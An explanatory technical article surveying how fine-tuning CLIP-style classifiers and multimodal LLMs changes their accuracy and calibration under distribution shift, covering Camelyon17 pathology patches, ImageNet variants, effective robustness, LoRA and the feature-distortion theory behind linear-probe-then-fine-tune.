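# Reliability of fine-tuned multimodal large language models under distribution shift

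## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and the two kinds of vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images together with text. Its developer first trains it on a large and varied collection, often hundreds of millions of images with their accompanying text. Other people can then fine-tune this pretrained model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a task of their own, such as sorting medical images or answering questions about photographs. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on data that resemble the smaller dataset, but it can lower accuracy on data that differ from it. Researchers have measured and partly repaired this loss mainly in image classifiers modelled on CLIP, a system that OpenAI published in 2021. The evidence is newer and more limited for multimodal large language models (multimodal LLMs), which take an image and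 a question and write an answer.

To find breast cancer that has spread, laboratories stain thin slices of lymph node with dyes and digitise them with a slide scanner. Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use, consists of small patches cut from such slides, and the model has to decide whether each patch contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. One test set has 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides, and another has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Tumour looks much the same at every hospital, but the dyes and scanners vary. The laboratories behind the Camelyon slides used three makes of scanner, according to *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, and earlier work that *WILDS* cites points to staining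 as the main difference between hospitals.

In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on these patches with each of the two common optimisers, SGD and AdamW, which are procedures for adjusting a model's weights in response to its errors. With SGD the model scored 99.4% on patches from the familiar hospitals and 83.2% at the new one. With AdamW it scored 99.6% and 95.9%. At the new hospital, the SGD model therefore got about one patch in six wrong and the AdamW model about one in 24. Testing only on the familiar hospitals would not have revealed this difference, because the two scores there were only 0.2 points apart.

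### How a CLIP-style model chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, compares every image with every text, and adjusts the networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N wrong ones.

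Classifying an image reuses this matching ability:

1. Write one sentence for each possible label, typically "a photo of a {class}".
2. Encode the image as a vector $z$ and each sentence as a vector $t_c$, all scaled to length 1.
3. Take the inner product of $z$ with every $t_c$ and pick the class with the highest.

A softmax turns the inner products into probabilities, with a learned scale $s$:

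$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\, z^\top t_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s\, z^\top t_{c'})}$$

This procedure requires no labelled examples, so a user can set up a new classifier by writing new sentences. This is called zero-shot use. On ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50 network, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The sentence template alone added 1.3 points over the bare class name, partly because a single word can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds).

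Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was poor at specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images, counting objects and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. On most of their datasets, it trailed a classifier trained on labelled examples by 10 to 25 percentage points, which is why people fine-tune.

### How a multimodal LLM writes an answer

A multimodal LLM attaches an image encoder to a chatbot-style language model. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors. LLaVA, an open model used in many of the experiments, takes this encoder from CLIP. A small network, the projector, converts the vectors to the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence and produces a probability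 for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It emits a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Training follows the same pattern. For an image $x_v$, a question $x_t$ and a reference answer of $M$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_m \mid x_v, x_t, y_{<m})$$

so the model pays a penalty at each position according to how little probability it gave the right token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. *MicroVQA++* (2025), a project on microscope images, shows what this looks like in fine-tuning. Each example bundles an instruction, one image and a question, and the loss runs over the whole written answer.

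Researchers call CLIP-style classifiers discriminative because they only have to tell the given options apart, and multimodal LLMs generative because they produce the answer itself. In statistics, "generative" often means modelling the inputs as well as the outputs, but a multimodal LLM in this setting models only the answer given the image and question. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, but abandoned this generative approach because it was too inefficient. Their language model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler method that ignored word order, and switching the simpler method to matching whole texts with images made it another four times more efficient.

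A CLIP-style tumour classifier always returns "tumour" or "normal", whether or not it is right, but a multimodal LLM can return a sentence about the colour of the cell nuclei or an answer to some other question. Because its output is open-ended, it is also harder to score. In visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a written question about an image, a common rule compares the model's answer with those of ten people and gives full marks if it matches at least three of them.

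### What can shift

Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. The patches from the three training hospitals are ID, and those from the new hospital are OOD. These terms fit a zero-shot model badly because it hasn't been fine-tuned, so Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) prefer "reference" and "shifted" data in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

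Some shifts are synthetic, meaning that researchers distort the test data on purpose. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applies 17 distortions to images, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, and 16 to text. For example, a strainer "filled with apples" becomes one "filled witj apples", or the whole caption is reworded as "Some apples are in an orange metal bowl strainer." In these tests, zoom blur did the most harm of the image distortions, and single-character errors did more harm than rewording. Natural shifts come from ordinary differences in the data, such as a different hospital, country, year or style of picture.

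With a CLIP-style classifier, usually only the image shifts. A VQA model also receives a question, so the questions and the usual answers can shift too. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing test sets by what differs from VQAv2, a collection of open-ended questions about images with 443,752 training examples.

| What shifts | Test set | Difference from VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
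| Image | IV-VQA | An object irrelevant to the question is missing, and the answer stays the same |
| Image | CV-VQA | An object the question depends on is missing, and the answer changes |
| Question | VQA-Rephrasings | Three other wordings of each question |
| Answer | VQA-CP | The usual link between a type of question and its common answers no longer holds |
| Image and question together | VQA-CE | Counterexamples to shortcuts that rely on cues from both |
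| Adversarial | AdVQA | People chose questions that a model had got wrong |
| Far | TextVQA | The answer requires reading text in the image |
| Far | VizWiz | Users' own photographs, with problems of quality and relevance |
| Far | OK-VQA | The answer requires knowledge that the image does not contain |

The answer shift is the least obvious of these. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can score well by learning to answer "tennis" while barely using the picture. Its accuracy then falls on a test set where tennis is less common.

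Huang and colleagues count the first six test sets as near OOD and the last three as far. The terms come from research on detecting unusual inputs, where near data look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far data differ in both appearance and meaning. These definitions fit VQA loosely, because a reworded question counts as near even though its meaning is unchanged. In practice, a test set counts as far when both its images and its questions come from different sources than those in VQAv2.

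Work on CLIP-style models relies above all on five natural shifts of ImageNet. A researcher fine-tunes on ImageNet's training photographs and then tests on:

- **ImageNet-V2**, a repeat of the original test set with new photographs. This is the mildest change of the five.
- **ImageNet-R**, which has renditions such as paintings and sculptures, for 200 of the classes.
- **ImageNet Sketch**, which replaces photographs with sketches.
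- **ObjectNet**, which shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A**, natural photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The difficulty is relative to that network, and a model that makes different mistakes may find the images easier.

Raw scores on these sets are not directly comparable. Zero-shot CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R (88.9%) than on ImageNet (76.2%), probably in part because ImageNet-R has 200 classes instead of 1,000.

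The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a CLIP-style model that was pretrained on 1.6 million pathology images with text and not fine-tuned. The model chose between "An H&E image of a tumor patch" and the same sentence with "normal" (H&E is the standard stain). Guan and Zhou compared two Camelyon17 hospitals with a reference group of three others. On one measure of distance, patches from the first hospital were about 130 times further from the reference group than random samples from that group were, and patches from the second were about 270 times further. But the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random tumour patch above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second.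 A distance between datasets reflects every change in appearance, including changes that don't affect the task.

### Full fine-tuning, linear probes and LoRA

Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in which weights they allow to change.

**Full fine-tuning** updates all of the model's weights. With a CLIP-style model, practitioners usually replace the text encoder with a matrix called the head, which has one column of weights per class, and train it together with the image encoder on the labelled images. The text encoder's sentence vectors already form such a matrix, which is why zero-shot CLIP counts as a linear classifier. In the hospital example, SGD updated the model's first layer much more than the layers above it. When Kumar and colleagues froze that layer, which holds under 1% of the weights, SGD's accuracy at the new hospital rose from 83.2% to 96.5%.

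**A linear probe** trains the head and freezes everything else, so fine-tuning only learns a new way to weight the pretrained features. This takes little compute but limits what the model can learn.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 correction has 131,072, under 1% as many.

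LoRA is common for multimodal LLMs because full fine-tuning of models this large takes a lot of memory. Two papers that both report "LoRA" may have trained quite different parts of the model. *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026) freezes LLaVA's vision encoder, trains the projector in full and adds rank-16 corrections to the language model's attention layers, while *MicroVQA++* extends the corrections to the other large matrices in each block.

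LoRA seems to be nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), both methods raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal LLM, by more than 60 points on simple perception puzzles, with LoRA only marginally behind. Freezing more of a network does not guarantee better results under shift. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) compares LoRA with linear probes, which keep the pretrained network frozen, on image models trained on tissue slides. Nearly all the models recognised dividing cells better with LoRA, on both familiar and unfamiliar tissue.

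### What reliability covers

Researchers measure accuracy under shift more than any other part of reliability. Accuracy is most of what they need to know about a classifier with fixed labels, but a model that writes its answers can fail in more ways.

A multimodal LLM has to attend to the question. If it is fine-tuned only to say whether a patch contains tumour, it might still answer "yes" or "no" when a user asks which stain the laboratory used. Measuring its accuracy on tumour questions would not detect this failure.

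A model should also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study that digitised identical slides on different scanners and found that calibration shifted with the scanner even where AUC barely changed. AUC does not reflect this kind of shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every tumour probability by a similar amount, the order stays the same, but a doctor who acts on any probability above 50% will now treat some healthy patches as suspect.

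Finally, developers train multimodal LLMs to refuse some requests, such as requests for help causing harm. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those refusals, even when the new data has nothing to do with safety. A fine-tuned model is reliable in this respect if it still refuses what the starting model refused.

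## What fine-tuning costs CLIP models on shifted images

Most later work on fine-tuned CLIP models starts from a measurement by Wortsman and colleagues. They used the strongest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into squares 14 pixels wide. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, once as a linear probe (which they call a linear classifier) and once in full, and tested each version on ImageNet and the five natural shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

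| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Full fine-tuning | Change, zero-shot to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

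Full fine-tuning cut the model's errors on ImageNet by about 40% but nearly doubled its error rate on ImageNet-R, from 11.0% to 20.2%. The average loss in accuracy across the five shifted sets understates the damage because it includes a gain on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. The average loss on the other four is 7.6 points. The linear classifier lost less on all four and was only one point less accurate than full fine-tuning on ImageNet. A comparison of the two approaches on ten datasets showed the same trade-off on average.

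### Effective robustness

The gain on ImageNet-V2 is not clear evidence of robustness. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on ImageNet-V2 too, whatever their training. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which compares 204 models, therefore separates what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts from what it achieves beyond that. The difference is the model's effective robustness:

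$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is accuracy on ImageNet, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to models that received ordinary training with no special robustness technique. The curve becomes almost a straight line if both accuracies are put on the logit scale, $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, obtained

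$$\beta(a) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left(0.9225 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(a) - 0.4896\right)$$

Putting the accuracies from the table into this curve gives the following:

- **Zero-shot CLIP** scores 76.6% on ImageNet, and logit(0.766) = 1.186. The curve gives 0.9225 × 1.186 − 0.4896 = 0.604, which converts back to 64.7%. The model scored 70.5% on ImageNet-V2, so ρ = +5.8 points.
- **Fine-tuned CLIP** scores 86.2%, and logit(0.862) = 1.832. The curve gives 1.200, or 76.9%. The model scored 76.8%, so ρ is −0.1, effectively zero.

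Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.3 points but eliminated the model's effective robustness there. The fine-tuned model does about as well on the new photographs as an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would.

A technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so researchers also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift. Effective robustness also depends on how well the curve fits the data. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fitted a curve for each of three tasks. The curves explained 94% of the variance on ImageNet and 96% on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, but only 50% on the Camelyon tumour patches. The researchers advise giving priority to relative robustness on Camelyon.

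### The first reports

Radford and colleagues first reported this loss in the paper that introduced CLIP. They found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts. When they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, a gain that had taken the field roughly three years, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Effective robustness also fell as they increased the number of labelled images per class from one to 128. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. They did not know whether full fine-tuning would behave the same way, but the table above shows that it causes a larger loss.

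Three months later, Andreassen and colleagues showed that the effect is not limited to CLIP. Most of their models were image classifiers pretrained on labels rather than captions, some of them on JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. They fine-tuned these models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then shrank. By the end of fine-tuning it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never had much effective robustness.

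In these experiments, accuracy kept rising on both the familiar and the shifted data, but the models lost their advantage over ordinary models. CLIP's losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are more serious because the fine-tuned model gets more images wrong than the model it started from.

Andreassen and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of robustness, but nothing they tried worked. To test whether forgetting the pretraining data was the cause, they fine-tuned a small ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness, so at least in that small network, retaining accuracy on the old task was not enough. Keeping the original class labels didn't help either, nor did changing the difficulty of the examples during training.

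### Why CLIP was robust in the first place

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers as possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

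To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained the same type of image encoder on these photographs in two ways, once with captions and CLIP's loss and once with ordinary class labels. On shifted images, the caption-trained models were about as accurate as ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so captions alone gave them no effective robustness. Fang et al. also pretrained a network without a language model, using only the images of a varied 15-million-image Flickr collection, then fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP.

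They concluded that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them. If this is right, it would help explain why fine-tuning on a single narrow collection of images reduces that robustness.

Zero-shot CLIP may also look more robust than it is. Wang, Jia and colleagues argue that some of its success on natural shifts could come from overlap between its training images and the test sets (*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2024). On synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks, zero-shot CLIP did worse than ordinary ImageNet models, by 11.8% on average. But overlap can't explain the whole loss from fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs CLIP cannot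 have seen because they are newer than its training data.

### ImageNet accuracy does not pick out the reliable model

The drop in accuracy on shifted images depends heavily on training settings that hardly affect ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The two models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted images.

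Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy can even reduce accuracy under shift. Raising it from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 under shift. The two optimisers in the hospital example showed the same pattern, performing almost equally on familiar patches but very differently at the new hospital.

Results from different research groups vary in the same way. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) fine-tuned the same ViT-B/16 model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses other researchers' results from fine-tuning that model as its baseline. The averages below cover ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, the four shifted sets that all three papers report.

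| Source of the figures | ImageNet after fine-tuning | Shifted average, before and after | ImageNet-A, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 59.4 → 54.9 | 49.8 → 36.7 |
| Nam and colleagues | 82.8 | 59.3 → 57.1 | 52.1 → 39.2 |
| Morelli and colleagues | 81.3 | 59.5 → 59.1 | 50.0 → 44.5 |

Two of these models have identical ImageNet accuracy, yet one lost 4.5 points under shift and the other 0.4. Any single figure for CLIP's loss from ordinary fine-tuning therefore applies only to the training recipe that produced it.

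More fine-tuning generally lowers accuracy on shifted images further. Nam and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of images showing the same kinds of object in several styles. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% on photographs but fell from 66.7% to 62.5% on paintings and from 56.9% to 50.6% on sketches, with smaller losses on clip art and infographics. Higher learning rates and more training steps both strengthened this pattern. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise describes how, as training continues, the model fits its training distribution more closely and gradually loses accuracy elsewhere.

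### Where the loss is small or absent

Fine-tuning raises accuracy under shift when the starting model is poor at the task. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to classify satellite images from FMoW, accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the shifted test set rose from 23.8% to 46.0%. On iWildCam, where the shifted photographs come from cameras in new places, macro F1 (which weights rare and common species equally) rose from 15.5 to 39.9. Scores on familiar data rose even more, so the gap between familiar and shifted data widened. On FMoW it grew from about 4 points to 27.

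Accuracy can also improve under a mild shift. On CIFAR-10.1, which repeats the CIFAR-10 test set with new pictures, it rose from 92.5% to 95.9%. But on one set of video frames, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 66.5%, although only a linear classifier had been trained. This may be partly because the classes in that set are broader than ImageNet's. To recognise a person, an ImageNet classifier has to combine its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while zero-shot CLIP can use the word "person".

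The starting model matters even more when labelled images are scarce. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the frozen features of CLIP ViT-B/16, using one to about 13 images per class for ImageNet and small subsets of the other two datasets. The table shows average accuracy over the training-set sizes.

| Task | Zero-shot, familiar | Trained, familiar | Zero-shot, shifted | Trained, shifted |
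|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 27.5 |
| iWildCam | 9.7 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Camelyon | 50.5 | 84.9 | 51.6 | 77.3 |

When few ImageNet photographs were available for training, a new classifier did worse than zero-shot CLIP, even on ImageNet itself. On Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP was barely better than chance at telling tumour from normal tissue, so fine-tuning could hardly reduce its accuracy. DINO, a model pretrained on ImageNet without labels, did better than CLIP on Camelyon's shifted patches, at 84.3%. Many techniques that improved robustness on ImageNet failed to do so on the other two datasets. The exception was averaging the weights of the starting and fine-tuned CLIP models, which helped on all three.

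*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a milder picture. Across seven fine-tuning strategies and six training domains, full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on other domains (73%), linear probing had the lowest (61%), and the other five were close together. These are peak values, so accuracy could have declined late in training. Still, the results suggest that changing more of the weights is not harmful in itself.

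### What CLIP studies measure now

The main benchmarks have changed little since 2021. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on the same five shifted sets. The differences between repair methods have become small. Morelli and colleagues' method averages 64.6% on four shifted sets, against 64.4% for the weight averaging that Wortsman and colleagues proposed. This 0.2-point difference is much smaller than the 4.2-point difference between the two fine-tuned baselines with equal ImageNet accuracy, so the choice of baseline matters when evaluating a new method.

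*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration as well as accuracy under shift for three sizes of CLIP model. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) also tests adversarial attacks, which deliberately change an image to cause an error. Under attack, both zero-shot and ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP scored close to 0% on ImageNet and its variants, so accuracy on natural shifts does not indicate resistance to attack.

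Morelli and colleagues tested whether a model fine-tuned on ImageNet could still classify images from four unrelated datasets, using CLIP's original text encoder to supply the labels. Average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.1%. They also examined the model's features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a feature vector into many components, some of which match recognisable concepts such as "ladder". After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the components active in the starting model were still active. Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder itself, since they trained it on the starting model and it could no longer reconstruct the fine-tuned model's features. Either way, fine-tuning had greatly changed the features, not just the classifier that uses them.

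## Feature distortion and training the head first

Fine-tuning a classifier usually starts with a new head whose weights are random. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) traced part of the accuracy lost under distribution shift to this random start. While the head is still wrong, training adjusts the features beneath it to reduce the error, mostly for inputs that resemble the training data. The finished head fits the adjusted features and gives wrong outputs for inputs whose features did not change.

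### Which features move

To prove this, Kumar and colleagues used a model simple enough to analyse exactly:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the matrix $B$ turns it into $k$ features, and the head $v$ is a list of $k$ weights that combines the features into one output. Pretraining supplies $B$. Fine-tuning changes both $v$ and $B$ to reduce the squared error on the training examples:

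$$\hat{L}(v,B) = \sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)^2$$

Let $S$ be the span of the training inputs, meaning every input that one can build by scaling them and adding them together. Kumar and colleagues have in mind about 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 dimensions in $S$ and 100 features, which leaves many directions outside $S$. In the tumour example, one of these might be a shade of stain that none of the training hospitals produces.

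The gradient of the loss with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2\sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, so that $x_i^\top u = 0$ for all $i$, then multiplying the gradient by $u$ gives zero, because every term contains $x_i^\top u$. The features $Bu$ therefore keep their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning, while the features of inputs inside $S$ change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. All inputs share one head, which also changes, so for an input outside $S$, pretrained features are combined with a changed head.

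### A worked example

The smallest case has two input numbers and one feature. The feature weights are $B = (b_1, b_2)$ and the head is a single number $v$, so the fitted model's input weights are $(v b_1, v b_2)$. The true weights are (1, 1), and pretraining has found perfect features, $B = (1, 1)$, so the correct head is $v = 1$. The only training example is $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 1$.

The second number in the training input is zero, so $b_2$ stays at 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the other two weights follow

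$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(v b_1 - 1)\, b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(v b_1 - 1)\, v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal. The squares $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ therefore change at the same rate, and $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$. These two conditions determine the result.

With a head that starts at zero, $v^2 - b_1^2 = -1$. Substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ gives $v^2(v^2 + 1) = 1$, so $v^2 \approx 0.618$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The table also shows a head that starts too large and one that a linear probe has already fitted.

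| Head at the start | $v^2 - b_1^2$ | Head at the end | $b_1$ at the end | Fitted weights (truth: 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.79 | 1.27 | (1, 0.79) |
| 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 0.55 | (1, 1.82) |
| 1 (from a linear probe) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

All three models fit the training example perfectly. On the unfamiliar input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1, the first model's prediction is 21% too low and the second's is 82% too high. Stopping early would not help, because the first head stays below 1 throughout training and the second stays above it. With the probed head, the error is already zero when joint training begins, so the weights don't change.

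The direction of the training data also matters. If the training input were (1, 1), parallel to the pretrained features, fine-tuning would scale both features equally and the head could correct for the scaling. Kumar and colleagues point out that even slight randomness in the data or the pretraining rules out exact alignment.

### The general result

With many features, the conserved quantity is the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$. The features outside $S$ stay fixed, so the model can be accurate there only if the head ends near the correct one. If the head starts far away, it has to move a long way to get there, and the conserved quantity then forces the features inside $S$ to move a long way too, which makes the output wrong for familiar inputs. A model whose head starts far from the correct one will therefore be wrong either outside $S$ or on familiar inputs.

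Kumar and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on OOD error that holds throughout training. The bound rises with the distance between the starting head and the correct one, and with the overlap between the pretrained features and the directions outside $S$. It falls as the number of features grows. The error in the pretrained features is also subtracted from it, so the bound is uninformative when those features are poor. The proof also assumes a large shift, meaning that the OOD data include directions the training data lack. It shows that fine-tuning errs in some of these directions, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that it errs in all of them.

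Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed. As the pretrained features get closer to perfect, its OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On ID data, full fine-tuning has lower error whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can correct them.

This suggests a two-stage method, linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head on frozen features and then trains the whole model. Other researchers had used the method before, but not to improve accuracy under shift. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT reaches zero OOD error if the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone would then be enough. They could not prove an upper limit on its error with imperfect features, which is the situation that matters in practice, so the case for LP-FT rests on experiments.

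### Ten test sets

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned image models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and smaller ResNet-50 networks for the rest. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, similar classes from another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
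| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, broad categories such as "fruit" | Other subtypes of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, animals such as black bears | Other subtypes, such as polar bears | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America | FMoW, Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
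| ImageNet | Average of ImageNet-V2, -R, Sketch and -A | 48.1 | 58.1 | about 60.6 |
| | **Average of the ten** | **59.3** | **66.2** | **68.9** |

On ID data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, the linear probe 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. LP-FT scored about 1 point higher than full fine-tuning on ID data and 10 points higher on OOD data, using about the same amount of computation.

Without DomainNet, the probe's average lead over full fine-tuning shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0, and LP-FT's shrinks from 9.6 to 7.9.

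The ImageNet comparison also favours LP-FT because full fine-tuning did unusually badly. It scored 27.8% on ImageNet-A, about 9 points below the lowest score that other groups got from ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model. Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for full fine-tuning and from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LP-FT, and report that the comparisons were not very sensitive to this choice. But the learning rate strongly affected how Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP models performed under shift, so some of LP-FT's gain on ImageNet may come from its smaller learning rates.

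### Testing the mechanism

The theory also predicts how features change inside the network, and Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's feature vector moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons (five datasets, two methods). The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW.

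OOD features move less than ID features during fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, but the difference is much smaller than in the simple model. In a linear network, features outside the span of the training data do not move at all, while in the real network, the OOD features on Living-17 moved 89% as far as the ID features. A deep network uses the same weights for all images, so a change made for one image affects the others. The mismatch between old features and a new head can therefore be only part of the problem.

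The prediction about early stopping held up better. Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose each method's settings and the stopping point for fine-tuning, which gives a best case that no practitioner could obtain. Full fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, still behind the linear probe at 67.1%. Better ID accuracy does not fully explain LP-FT's advantage, because at checkpoints where both methods scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

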